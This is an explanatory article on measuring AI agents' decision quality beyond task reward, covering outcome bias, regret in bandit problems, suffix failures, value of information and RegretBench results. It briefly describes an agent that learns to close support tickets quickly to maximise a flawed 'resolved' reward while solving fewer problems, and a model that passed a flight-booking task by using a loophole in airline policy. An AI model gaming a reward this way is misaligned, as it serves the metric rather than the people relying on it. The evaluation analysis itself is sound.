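# Measuring the decision quality of AI agents beyond task reward

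## Why a good score does not prove a good decision

An AI agent's decision quality is how well it chose given what it could know at the time, regardless of what happened afterwards. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives feedback, often over many steps. It might fix bugs in a code repository, book flights or play poker. Most benchmarks grade only the result. A coding agent, for example, gets a 1 if the repaired code passes its tests and a 0 if it doesn't. This kind of grading is easy and objective, and it is enough for some purposes. But it is a weak guide to whether the agent chose well, because chance can make a bad choice succeed or a good one fail.

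### The basic terms

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes the policy as π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The rule may be explicit, or it may be encoded in a language model's weights, where nobody can read it directly. A decision point is a moment when the agent has at least two available actions. A run is one attempt at a task, and its trajectory is the full record of observations, actions and results in order.

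Task reward is the score that a benchmark gives to a run, and what it measures depends on what earns the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying the flight is booked. The real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

The expected value of an action is its average result: multiply each possible result by its probability and add up. If the agent still has steps to take, the average depends on what it does next, so evaluators fix a policy for the rest of the run. This gives the action value, written Q:

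Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | observed situation s, action a now, policy π afterwards]

Here E means the average over all possible random outcomes, and the r's are the rewards from this action to the end of the run. On a benchmark where the only reward is a final 1 or 0, Q is the probability of passing after taking this action. In the simplest sense, a good decision is an action with the highest available Q, or close to it.

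### A certain 60 or a coin flip for 100

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A gives 60 points for certain, and option B gives 100 or 0 with equal chance. The action values are 60 and 50, so an agent that chooses B scores 10 points less on average. But in half of runs B gives 100 points, so an agent that chooses B scores higher than one that chooses A, despite making the worse decision.

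Averaging over more runs reduces the noise, but slowly. B's payoff has a standard deviation of 50, so the average of n runs has a standard error (its typical distance from the true mean) of 50/√n. The 10-point gap equals two standard errors when n = (2 × 50/10)² = 100.

| Runs of B | Standard error of B's average | Chance that B's average is above 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 15.8 | 17% |
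| 25 | 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 5 | 2% |

If A paid 55 instead, the gap would halve and the number of runs needed would rise to 400. Someone who knows the probabilities can judge a single choice of B without repeated runs. They subtract B's expected payoff of 50 from A's 60 and report an expected loss of 10 before the coin lands.

That verdict assumes the agent should maximise points. If only scores above 70 win a prize, B is the right choice, so evaluators need to state a decision's goal before they can grade it.

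### Four weaknesses of task reward

Luck affects real agents even when the task has no built-in randomness, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and tools do not always respond the same way. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues whose fixes are graded by automated tests. They ran three models in two scaffolds (the software that passes a model its context and carries out its tool calls), ten times at each of two randomness settings. Among ten runs of the same setup, scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the sampling randomness to zero did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, and they estimated that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times.

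Benchmark-wide averages can be steadier than this. In *MM-ToolSandbox* (2026), a test of agents that call tools in response to images, three complete repeats gave standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6, and the models' ranking did not change. Much of the noise is in the results for individual tasks. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web agents, describes pairs of runs that have nearly identical overall success rates but different outcomes on a meaningful fraction of the tasks. On one workflow in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which uses real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run, matching Claude Opus's best score, but could not reproduce that result and scored 0.10 on another. Few agent benchmarks offer a way to subtract part of the luck from a score, as researchers can do for the luck of the cards in poker.

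A single pass or fail result also gives very little information about a long run. The 60,000 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected contain 1.88 million tool calls, about 31 per result. A hypothetical agent that makes 31 choices, gets each one right with probability 0.98, and fails the task if it makes any mistake would pass 0.98³¹, or 53%, of its runs. Its failed runs would contain between one and two mistakes on average, so an evaluator who treated every choice in them as suspect would be wrong about nearly all of them. Real agents can recover from errors, so passing runs can contain bad choices too. Anthropic recommends partial credit, so that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund scores higher than one that fails immediately. This is an improvement, but it still grades only milestones and not the choices between them.

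Two agents can also earn the same score when only one of them made a good decision. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) sorts an agent's control decisions into six kinds: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm and recover. In one of its examples, a user says "reschedule the meeting" when two meetings match the description. The agent should ask which one. If it guesses and happens to move the right meeting, the calendar looks the same as if it had asked, and a grader that checks only the calendar gives full marks in both cases. The next time the agent guesses between two meetings, it has an even chance of moving the wrong one. A score can also fail to reflect inefficiency. Mazaheri and Mazaheri audited fifteen agent benchmarks and judged that none treats efficiency as a main scoring axis.

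Finally, the score may omit something that matters. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. This figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had actually merged. Some objections concerned style, but others were that the patch broke other code or did not fix the issue. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share for current agents may well be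 different.

One response is to add the missing criterion to the grade. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a coding benchmark built around whether a maintainer would merge the change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric, written by maintainers, that covers style and project conventions as well as correct behaviour. A longer list of criteria leaves out less, but nobody can be sure it is complete, and an agent that passes by breaking a rule the grader never checks will still get full marks.

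Scores can also be unfairly low. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, the same model's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed faults in the grading and tasks and used a less restrictive scaffold.

### Outcome bias

Someone could instead read the trajectory and judge the choices directly, but they would usually know how the run ended, and people find it hard to set that knowledge aside.

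Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed in five experiments that people rate the same decision higher when it turns out well. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds and in another the man dies; everything else is the same. The students' average rating of the decision was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Across all the matched pairs, the version with the good outcome scored 0.70 higher. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but those seven also showed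 the bias.

In medical cases, people may suspect that the doctor knew something extra. The third experiment ruled out that explanation by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. One was very similar to the 60-or-100 choice and offered either a certain $100 or an even chance of $200 or nothing. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 3.0 when it won and −8.9 when it lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when the person had turned it down. People rated taking the certain $100 at 18.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 12.4 if it would have paid $200.

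The original samples were small. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. This effect is larger than the one in 1988, but the sizes are hard to compare because the studies used different designs. Most participants thought outcomes should count, but the bias also appeared among the 44 who said they should not.

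According to Baron and Hershey, it is a mistake to let the outcome change the verdict on a decision when the judge already has all the information the decision-maker had. An evaluator with an agent's complete trajectory is often close to that position. When the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision, which is why it is reasonable to investigate a space-shuttle accident. Outcomes can also teach a decision-maker about the odds in similar choices later on.

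Agents that learn from their own runs can make a related error. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave 11 language models records of a task with two tools, one clearly more reliable than the other. A scripted earlier run had used the better tool and failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full reliability log before choosing a tool. The fresh sessions picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, avoiding a tool that has just failed is defensible, since the tool might be broken. Six models showed the effect, while for the five Claude and GPT models any effect was small.

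### Judging by what the agent knew

A decision-time judgement uses only the options, odds and stakes the agent knew when it chose. A hindsight judgement also uses what happened next. The psychologist Ward Edwards, quoted by Baron and Hershey, called a decision "a bet". In the 60-or-100 example, choosing B looks in hindsight like a gain of 40 over option A if B pays 100, and a loss of 60 if B pays nothing. The choice is the same in both cases, so neither number measures how good it was. The decision-time loss is 10, the average of the two equally likely results (half of 40 minus half of 60 is −10).

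Knowing an outcome also leads people to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, an effect called hindsight bias that Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975. Baron and Hershey separate it from outcome bias by telling their participants the probabilities. Someone reading an agent's log is exposed to both biases. A warning at step 4 looks obvious to a reader who has seen the crash at step 20, but less so if they also consider the dozen other warnings that led to nothing.

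*Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) applies the distinction to insurance. A system must send each claim to ordinary handling or to a specialist, months before anyone learns whether the claim will turn into a lawsuit. An evaluator can check whether the system's choices match the labels in a historical dataset, or whether it combined probabilities and consequences in line with a stated standard, such as maximising expected utility. Labels are useful evidence, but if a label marks a choice as correct simply because the claim never escalated, it partly reflects luck.

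Judging a decision by the information available when it was made requires probabilities, which the evaluator often has to estimate outside games and synthetic tests. If those estimates are bad, a confident judgment based on them may be worse than an average of noisy scores.

### When average reward is enough

The reward hypothesis is a serious argument for trusting the score. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* defines it as the claim that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If the benchmark's reward is that number, average reward over many representative runs is a sound measure of the policy. An agent with a reliably higher average is choosing better overall, even if its trajectories look odd.

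Practitioners have their own reasons to grade agents on results. Anthropic's engineers found that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls made tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes the test designers did not anticipate. They say it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also recommends outcome-based checks for complex tasks, and it recommends using pass rates over many runs because single runs are noisy.

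This argument is right only when its conditions hold. Repetition deals with luck but doesn't fix an incomplete reward, so the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers would remain after a million runs. An average over test cases also doesn't carry over to deployment if the cases there are different. Even a perfect average describes only the policy as a whole. An insurer can't use it to judge whether the system handled one particular claim sensibly, and a developer can't use it to find which of 31 tool calls to fix.

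Judging an agent's choices raises several questions that need their own measures. How much value did a choice give up compared with a better one? Did the agent misjudge the odds, or judge them correctly and still choose badly? How much of the result was luck? What would have happened if the agent had acted differently at the same point, and can we estimate that from old logs without rerunning the agent? Would it choose the same way if the task's wording or a tool's behaviour changed? Did it get its result by means that the people relying on it would accept?

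## Regret in repeated choices

Regret is the value an agent gives up by not taking the best available action. For a single decision, it is the highest action value on offer minus the value of the action taken:

regret(s, a) = max over a′ of Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

The expected loss of 10 points from choosing the coin flip over the certain 60 is one example.

One decision rarely reveals much about an agent, so evaluators usually let it choose many times and add up what it loses. To measure these losses, they have to decide what to compare the agent with.

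### Adding regret up

Suppose an agent faces the same actions for T rounds, and each action a pays μ(a) on average. Write μ* for the best of these averages and aₜ for the action taken in round t. The cumulative regret of one run is

R_T = [μ* − μ(a₁)] + [μ* − μ(a₂)] + … + [μ* − μ(a_T)]

If two actions have average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, and the agent takes the worse one in 30 of 100 rounds, its cumulative regret is 30 × 0.2 = 6. The formula uses these averages instead of the rewards the agent received, which removes most of the effect of luck. A few unlucky early rewards can still lead an agent to avoid the better action, so evaluators average over many runs to estimate expected regret. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) write expected regret as Tμ* − E[μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)] in *DORA Explorer*.

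Some environments have no fixed average rewards, because prices drift or opponents adapt. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) uses a definition that works for any sequence of rewards. Regret is what the best single action would have earned over the whole run, minus what the agent earned. Suppose action A gives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 over four rounds and action B gives 0, 1, 1, 1. The best single action is B, which would have earned 3. An agent that plays A, A, B, B also earns 3, so its regret is 0. An agent that plays A, B, B, B earns 4, so its regret is −1, because it did better than any single action. Dynamic regret is a stricter version that compares the agent with the best action in each round. Those actions would have earned 4 in total, so the agent that played A, A, B, B has a dynamic regret of 1.

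A policy can also have low regret because it happens to suit one environment. An agent that always presses the first button has zero regret whenever the first button is best. To correct for this, evaluators can draw many environments from a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible environments, and average the regret across them. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this by drawing new average payoffs for every game. The average regret depends on the prior, so an evaluator who trusts no prior can compare policies by their worst-case regret instead, as the minimax regret rule does.

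| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Regret of one decision | How much value did this choice give up? |
| Cumulative regret | How much did the choices in this run cost altogether? |
| Expected regret | How much does this policy lose on average in this environment? |
| Regret against the best fixed action in hindsight | Would sticking to one action have paid more, given the rewards that actually came? |
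| Regret averaged over a prior | How much does this policy lose across the environments we expect it to meet? |

Cumulative regret compares the agent with one that knew each action's average reward from the start. A learner has to try unfamiliar actions, which can add regret even when trying them was sensible given the information available. To estimate how much regret comes from not knowing the averages, evaluators use a good learning algorithm as a reference policy and run it on the same problem.

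### Why slow growth counts as learning

An agent that learns nothing keeps losing at the same rate, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If regret grows more slowly than that, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, an agent whose regret after T rounds is √T has lost 10 after 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. Researchers call this growth sublinear and the agent "no-regret", even though its total regret is still growing.

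The claim that an agent's regret grows sublinearly is about infinitely many rounds, so no experiment can confirm it. Park and colleagues proposed two statistical checks. The first tests whether regret per round falls from one round to the next more often than chance would explain. The second fits a line to the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of the number of rounds, where a slope below 1 suggests sublinear growth. In one 500-round test with randomly drawn losses, GPT-4o had a slope of 0.85, which means doubling the rounds multiplies regret by about 1.8. Follow-the-regularised-leader, a standard algorithm that favours the actions with the best record while keeping some weight on the others, had a slope of 0.60, or a factor of 1.5. GPT-4o passed, but its factor was close to 2, which would indicate no learning.

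### Bandits and two reference policies

The multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is the simplest problem in which an agent has to learn which action is best. Each of several arms gives a random reward with its own fixed average, which the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees only the reward from the arm it pulls. It has to both explore, by pulling arms it knows little about, and exploit, by pulling the arm that looks best. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists online recommendation and advertising among the uses of bandit algorithms.

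The greedy policy tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the best average reward so far. It can get stuck on a worse arm. For example, if two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise, there is a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% chance that the better arm gives 0 on its first pull and the worse arm gives 1. The agent then never tries the better arm again, because that arm's average is 0 and the worse arm's average will always be above 0.

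UCB, short for upper confidence bound, avoids this by giving a bonus to arms with few pulls. It tries each arm once and then, in every round, pulls the arm with the highest score:

score = average reward so far + c√(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the agent has pulled this arm, and c sets how much the agent explores. Suppose c is 1 and the agent has made 20 pulls. Arm A gave a reward of 1 on 9 of 15 pulls, an average of 0.60, and arm B on 2 of 5, an average of 0.40. The bonuses are √(3.00/15) = 0.45 for A and √(3.00/5) = 0.77 for B, so the scores are 1.05 and 1.17. UCB selects B, although A has the higher average. If that pull gives no reward, B's average falls to 0.33 and its bonus to 0.71. B's score is then just below A's, so UCB selects A next.

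Thompson sampling explores by drawing random values from a probability distribution that it keeps for each arm's average reward. In each round, it draws one value per arm, pulls the arm with the highest draw and updates that arm's distribution with the reward (*Ballad*, 2026). In the same example, if the agent starts with no preference, A's distribution centres on about 0.59 and B's on 0.43. B's distribution is wider because it rests on less evidence. Thompson sampling would pull B about 23% of the time, because that is how often a draw from B's distribution beats a draw from A's.

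When the arms' averages do not change, both algorithms have provably sublinear regret, which is why they are the usual yardsticks.

### An average that hides stuck runs

An agent facing the 0.7 and 0.5 arms might get stuck on the worse arm in 20% of runs and play perfectly in the rest. Its mean regret is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 per round, or 40 after 1,000 rounds. No single run has a regret of 40, because one run in five has a regret of 200 and the others, including the typical run, have none.

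A second agent might keep exploring and take the worse arm in 20% of rounds in every run. Its mean regret is also 40. The first agent needs to explore more early and the second needs to explore less later, so a developer who sees only the mean can't tell what to fix. Small samples make this worse, because there is an 11% chance that none of ten runs of the first agent gets stuck.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure that separates the two cases. A run has a suffix failure at round t if the agent never chooses the best arm from round t to the end. The suffix failure frequency is the share of runs where this happens, usually with t set to the halfway point. It is 20% for the agent that gets stuck and practically zero for the one that never settles.

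In one experiment, GPT-4 played a five-armed bandit for 100 rounds. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others paid 1 with probability 0.4. On the experiment's reward scale, an agent scores 0 if its expected reward is no better than that of the worse arms, and 1 if it always pulls the best arm.

| Policy | Median reward | Suffix failure frequency |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% |
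| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 0.47 | 0% |

GPT-4 with the basic prompt earned more reward than UCB, but in half of its runs it never chose the best arm during the second half of the run. With only ten runs per prompt, the rewards were too noisy to show this failure. In a longer experiment of 500 rounds, with 20 runs, more than 60% of runs got stuck in this way and the reward fell well below UCB's. The prompt that worked hinted that the model should explore, replaced the raw history with each arm's average and pull count, and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

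Suffix failure frequency can also mislead, because an agent that picks arms at random forever will get a perfect score of zero. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore also recorded how often each policy pulled its least-used arm, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even use. With two prompts, GPT-4 had no suffix failures but scored 0.41 and 0.49 on this scale, compared with 0.18 for UCB, and earned poor rewards.

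Gurjar and colleagues reported both suffix failures and regret for Llama-3.1 8B over 500 rounds. With the sampling temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words) at 0, the model had suffix failures in 90% of runs and a mean regret of 90.0. This is consistent with 18 of the 20 runs losing 0.2 in every round and the other two losing nothing. Raising the temperature to 1 barely helped, because randomness in the wording often leaves the chosen action the same. Their method, DORA Explorer, has the model list several different actions, scores each by how probable the model finds its wording, and samples among them, almost evenly at first and later mostly from the highest-scoring ones. It had no suffix failures and a regret of 28.7, while UCB had a suffix failure rate of 1.1% and a regret of 17.6. If UCB's regret is roughly the loss that can't be avoided without knowing the arms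 in advance, the model with DORA lost about 11 more than it had to. The model is small, and the schedule for reducing exploration was set in advance, which suits a bandit better than a task of unknown length.

### Normalised regret

A regret of 40 is large if the agent could have lost 50 and small if it could have lost 5,000. Normalised regret divides by the amount at stake, and the usual choice is the regret of always taking the worst action:

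normalised regret = R_T / (T × [μ* − μ of the worst action])

The result ranges from 0 to 1. The agent that gets stuck in 20% of runs has a mean of 40/(1,000 × 0.2) = 0.2.

This number depends heavily on the payoff of the worst action. If three arms pay 75, 50 and 25, an agent that always pulls the middle one has a normalised regret of 0.5. If we add an arm that pays −925 and the agent never pulls it, its normalised regret falls to 0.025. Comparing with random choice has a similar weakness, since adding terrible options lowers the average payoff of random choice. Evaluators should therefore report the unscaled regret as well.

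Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, used normalised regret to show how much the names of the arms affect a language model's choices. In the main comparison, the three arms paid fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25. When the arms had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B's regret was 0.16, close to UCB's 0.15. It fell to 0.00 when the names were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" and matched the payoffs, and rose to 0.79 when the top and bottom names were swapped. In a version about recommending clothes, OLMo-3.1 32B went from 0.00 to 1.00, meaning it took the worst action in essentially every round. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at or near 0.15 in most conditions but reached 0.56 with misleading clothing names. Each condition had only ten runs.

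A score of 0.00 beats UCB because the names revealed the best option and the model had nothing to learn. Using such hints is sensible when names are usually accurate, but an evaluator who wants to measure learning has to shuffle the names and positions between runs, as Austin and colleagues did with their meaningless names. *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-arm test in which the better arm is always slot machine 2. It reports that Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time and beat the standard algorithms, but a fixed preference for the number 2 would also produce a high score.

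### What language models have done

Park and colleagues' experiments, mainly on the now-dated GPT-4 and GPT-4o, show how much a regret-based assessment depends on the environment. The setting was easier than a bandit because the model saw the loss for every action after each round. Regret was sublinear for most of the loss sequences, whether random or following a trend, and in most of the repeated games between models. Sometimes GPT-4 had lower regret than standard no-regret algorithms. It also did well on an alternating sequence designed to defeat a learner that always chooses the action with the lowest total loss so far, because it recognized the pattern.

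This no longer held after two simple changes. In one, the better action still alternated, but the researchers added noise to make the pattern harder to predict. In the other, GPT-4 stated its probabilities first, and the environment then assigned a loss of 10 to the action GPT-4 favoured and 0 to the other. An agent that always commits fully to one action loses 10 every round in this game. Because the two actions' losses add up to 10 per round, at least one action has an average loss of 5 or less, so the agent's regret averages at least 5 per round however long the game runs. An agent can avoid this only by splitting its probability between the actions. In 20 repeats of each case, the researchers could not rule out linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

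Summarising the history also had opposite effects in the two 2024 studies. It was part of the only prompt that worked in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study, but in the other it made GPT-4's regret much worse on a patterned sequence. A summary of averages is enough when the arms never change, but it leaves out the order of events, which an agent needs to find a pattern.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes of high regret in Google's Gemma2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The most common cause was greediness. In games with ten arms and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only 65% of the arms on average and mostly stopped trying new ones after about ten rounds. If the best arm is equally likely to be any of the ten, these models would never try it in about a third of games. The smallest model also had a frequency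 bias: when one action appeared many times in the history, the model copied it in 96% of cases, regardless of its reward, compared with 14% for the largest model.

They then asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. But when the calculation was right, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best-scoring arm it had already tried. They call this mismatch the knowing-doing gap. When they made the model try every arm once at the start, its regret came close to UCB's, which suggests that it could use information well enough but did not explore enough to get it.

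*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for Qwen2.5-7B, which had to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. Unaided, the model came to favour the worse helper in 50% of runs. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt reduced this to 23.3%, and having a calculator supply the scores reduced it to zero, with regret almost equal to UCB's. So this model did act on the correct scores when it was given them. With only two helpers, though, no options remain untried after the first few rounds, and untried options were what Gemma2 handled badly.

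The same study tested GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen over 30 runs of 50 rounds, with helpers at 0.6 and 0.5. All three models tended to commit to one helper early and stay with it, and sometimes it was the worse one. GPT-5 explored more than the other two, but still much less consistently than UCB. The models also stuck with one helper when both were equally good, which looks the same but adds no regret.

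Zhang and colleagues compared models with existing data from human players. In a two-armed game of ten rounds, everyone's regret was low, and the differences amounted to about one bad choice. In a four-armed game whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, the 31 human players had the lowest regret. Letting models reason before answering lowered their regret, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the human level and beat the standard algorithms. Those algorithms assume fixed average payoffs, so they are a weak baseline for this game.

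In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on a game in which a player samples four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and then has to name the odd one out. An optimal player succeeds in 67.8% of games. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, each succeeded in about 61%. The researchers measured how much each player lost by sampling the wrong buttons and how much by drawing the wrong conclusion from the samples. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several reasoning models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at choosing what to sample.

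These results suggest that exploration is the weaker skill in models up to GPT-5, though it may be improving. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents explored text environments with no task to do. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5% of the checkpoints and GPT-4.1 reached 49.3%. These figures measure coverage rather than regret, and an agent that explores thoroughly can still make bad use of what it finds. None of these studies tested the leading models of December 2026, so their performance on the same bandits is unknown.

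### When low regret means little

Measuring regret requires knowing or computing the best action, which is easy in an artificial bandit because the researcher sets the payoffs. When a coding agent decides which file to open, nobody knows the value of each option. Evaluators can measure regret against a reference policy instead, but then the result depends on how good the reference is. In Schmied and colleagues' games with 20 arms and 50 rounds, the larger Gemma2 models had lower regret than UCB. UCB had to use 20 of its 50 rounds to try each arm once, so it was a poor reference for such a short game.

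Regret in hindsight has another weakness when the agent's choices affect what others do. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The opponent cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that defects for 100 rounds earns 5 + 99 = 104. Against the opponent's recorded moves, always cooperating would have earned only 3, so the agent has zero regret. But if the agent had cooperated throughout, the opponent would have too, and the agent would have earned 300.

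Finally, low regret does not indicate good decisions if the reward is wrong. Suppose a customer-service agent can close a ticket quickly or investigate it properly. A quick close gets the ticket marked as resolved 90% of the time but solves the customer's problem only 40% of the time. For an investigation, the figures are 70% and 65%. An agent rewarded for resolved tickets will learn to close them quickly, and its regret per ticket will fall towards zero. Measured by problems solved, however, each quick close has an expected regret of 0.25, which amounts to 250 fewer problems solved per thousand tickets. An agent that was worse at learning to maximize the reward would investigate more often and so solve more problems.

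## Regret when the agent can ask, check or stop

A bandit agent learns about the arms as a side effect of pulling them. Many agents can also get information directly, by asking the user a question, running a test or checking a partner's work. Asking a question earns no reward by itself, so an evaluator who looked only at immediate reward would count every question as a loss. An evaluator who uses action values avoids this mistake, because they include the expected reward from the better choices that the answer makes possible.

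### What a question is worth

The expected value of information is how much more reward an agent can expect if it chooses after learning something instead of before. If X is what it would learn and U(a) is the reward from action a, then

value of information = E[max over a of E(U(a) | X)] − max over a of E(U(a))

The first term is the best the agent could do after each possible answer, averaged over the answers. The second is the best it can do now. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes another measure, the highest price the agent should pay for the information. The two measures are equal for an agent that maximises average reward, but they can rank sources of information differently if the agent dislikes risk.

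Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a correct answer scores 1 while a wrong one scores 0. An assistant that answers at once should assume the more likely meaning, and it succeeds 60% of the time. It can first ask the user a question, which subtracts 0.05 from its score, and the reply indicates the right meaning 80% of the time. Asking and following the reply adds 0.20 to its expected score, or 0.15 after the penalty, so answering at once has a regret of 0.15. If the penalty were 0.25, asking would be the mistake, with a regret of 0.05.

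Now suppose that replies are right only 55% of the time. A reply that favours the less likely meaning raises its probability from 0.40 to 0.45, so the assistant should still give the same answer. Because no reply would change the best answer, the question has zero value even though it changes the assistant's beliefs, and asking it wastes 0.05.

The same calculation shows when to stop. Suppose that, in the example with 80% reliable replies, the assistant can ask a second, equally reliable question. If the first reply supports the likelier meaning, the probability of that meaning rises to 0.86 and no second reply could change the answer, so the assistant should stop. If the first reply supports the other meaning, that meaning's probability is only 0.73. A second question would then raise the chance of success to 0.80, a gain of 0.07, which is more than the 0.05 deducted for asking. An assistant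 that asks again only in this case earns 0.76 on average. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler one-step value, which assumes that the agent acts immediately after one answer. Here that gives 0.75, only 0.01 less.

Evaluators can also use expected regret as an upper limit on the value of any question. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the amount an agent stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information, which is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in the example. Sometimes getting information takes time instead of money. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) multiplies the reward by a discount γ for each step taken, so looking something up is worthwhile if γ times the chance of success afterwards is at least the chance of success now. If those chances are 0.8 and 0.6, γ has to be at least 0.75.

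### How RegretBench scores a conversation

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen et al., 2026) introduces RegretBench, which applies regret to whole conversations. Each conversation starts with an ambiguous request, such as "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" Several forts have that name, and the benchmark selects one as the user's hidden intent. It also stores the variables that distinguish the possible intents, such as the country.

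The model can ask up to five questions in its own words. A program maps each question to the closest stored variable, or marks it as unsupported if it doesn't match any. A simulated user, whose replies come from GPT-5 Nano, then answers according to the hidden intent. The reward for the conversation is

R = U − C − P

U is 1 if the model settles on the right intent and 0 otherwise. C is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model produced, multiplied by a fixed weight. P is the sum of penalties for events such as unsupported questions, unhelpful replies, repeated questions after the intent is clear, and failing to answer before the limit.

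The benchmark averages R over all possible intents, treating them as equally likely. Regret is the average reward of a reference planner minus that of the model. The planner chooses directly among the stored variables, with the same costs, limit and assumptions about how users reply.

Normalised regret divides by the amount that asking could have gained:

normalised regret = (R of planner − R of model) / max(R of planner − R of best immediate answer, ε)

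The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A model scores 0 if it matches the planner, 1 if it does as well as answering at once, and more than 1 if it does worse. In the earlier one-question example, a planner would earn 0.75 and an immediate answer 0.60. An assistant that earned 0.70 would have a regret of 0.05 and a normalised regret of 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33.

### Equal success and unequal reward

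These are some of the results on factual questions with a cooperative user:

| Model | Success | Questions per run | Reward | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.839 | 1.38 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.563 |
| GPT 4.1 | 0.793 | 1.20 | 0.658 | 0.337 | 0.582 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 0.754 | 1.16 | 0.624 | 0.372 | 0.644 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.795 | 2.14 | 0.439 | 0.557 | 0.972 |
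| K2Think V2 | 0.745 | 4.08 | −4.236 | 5.231 | 8.752 |

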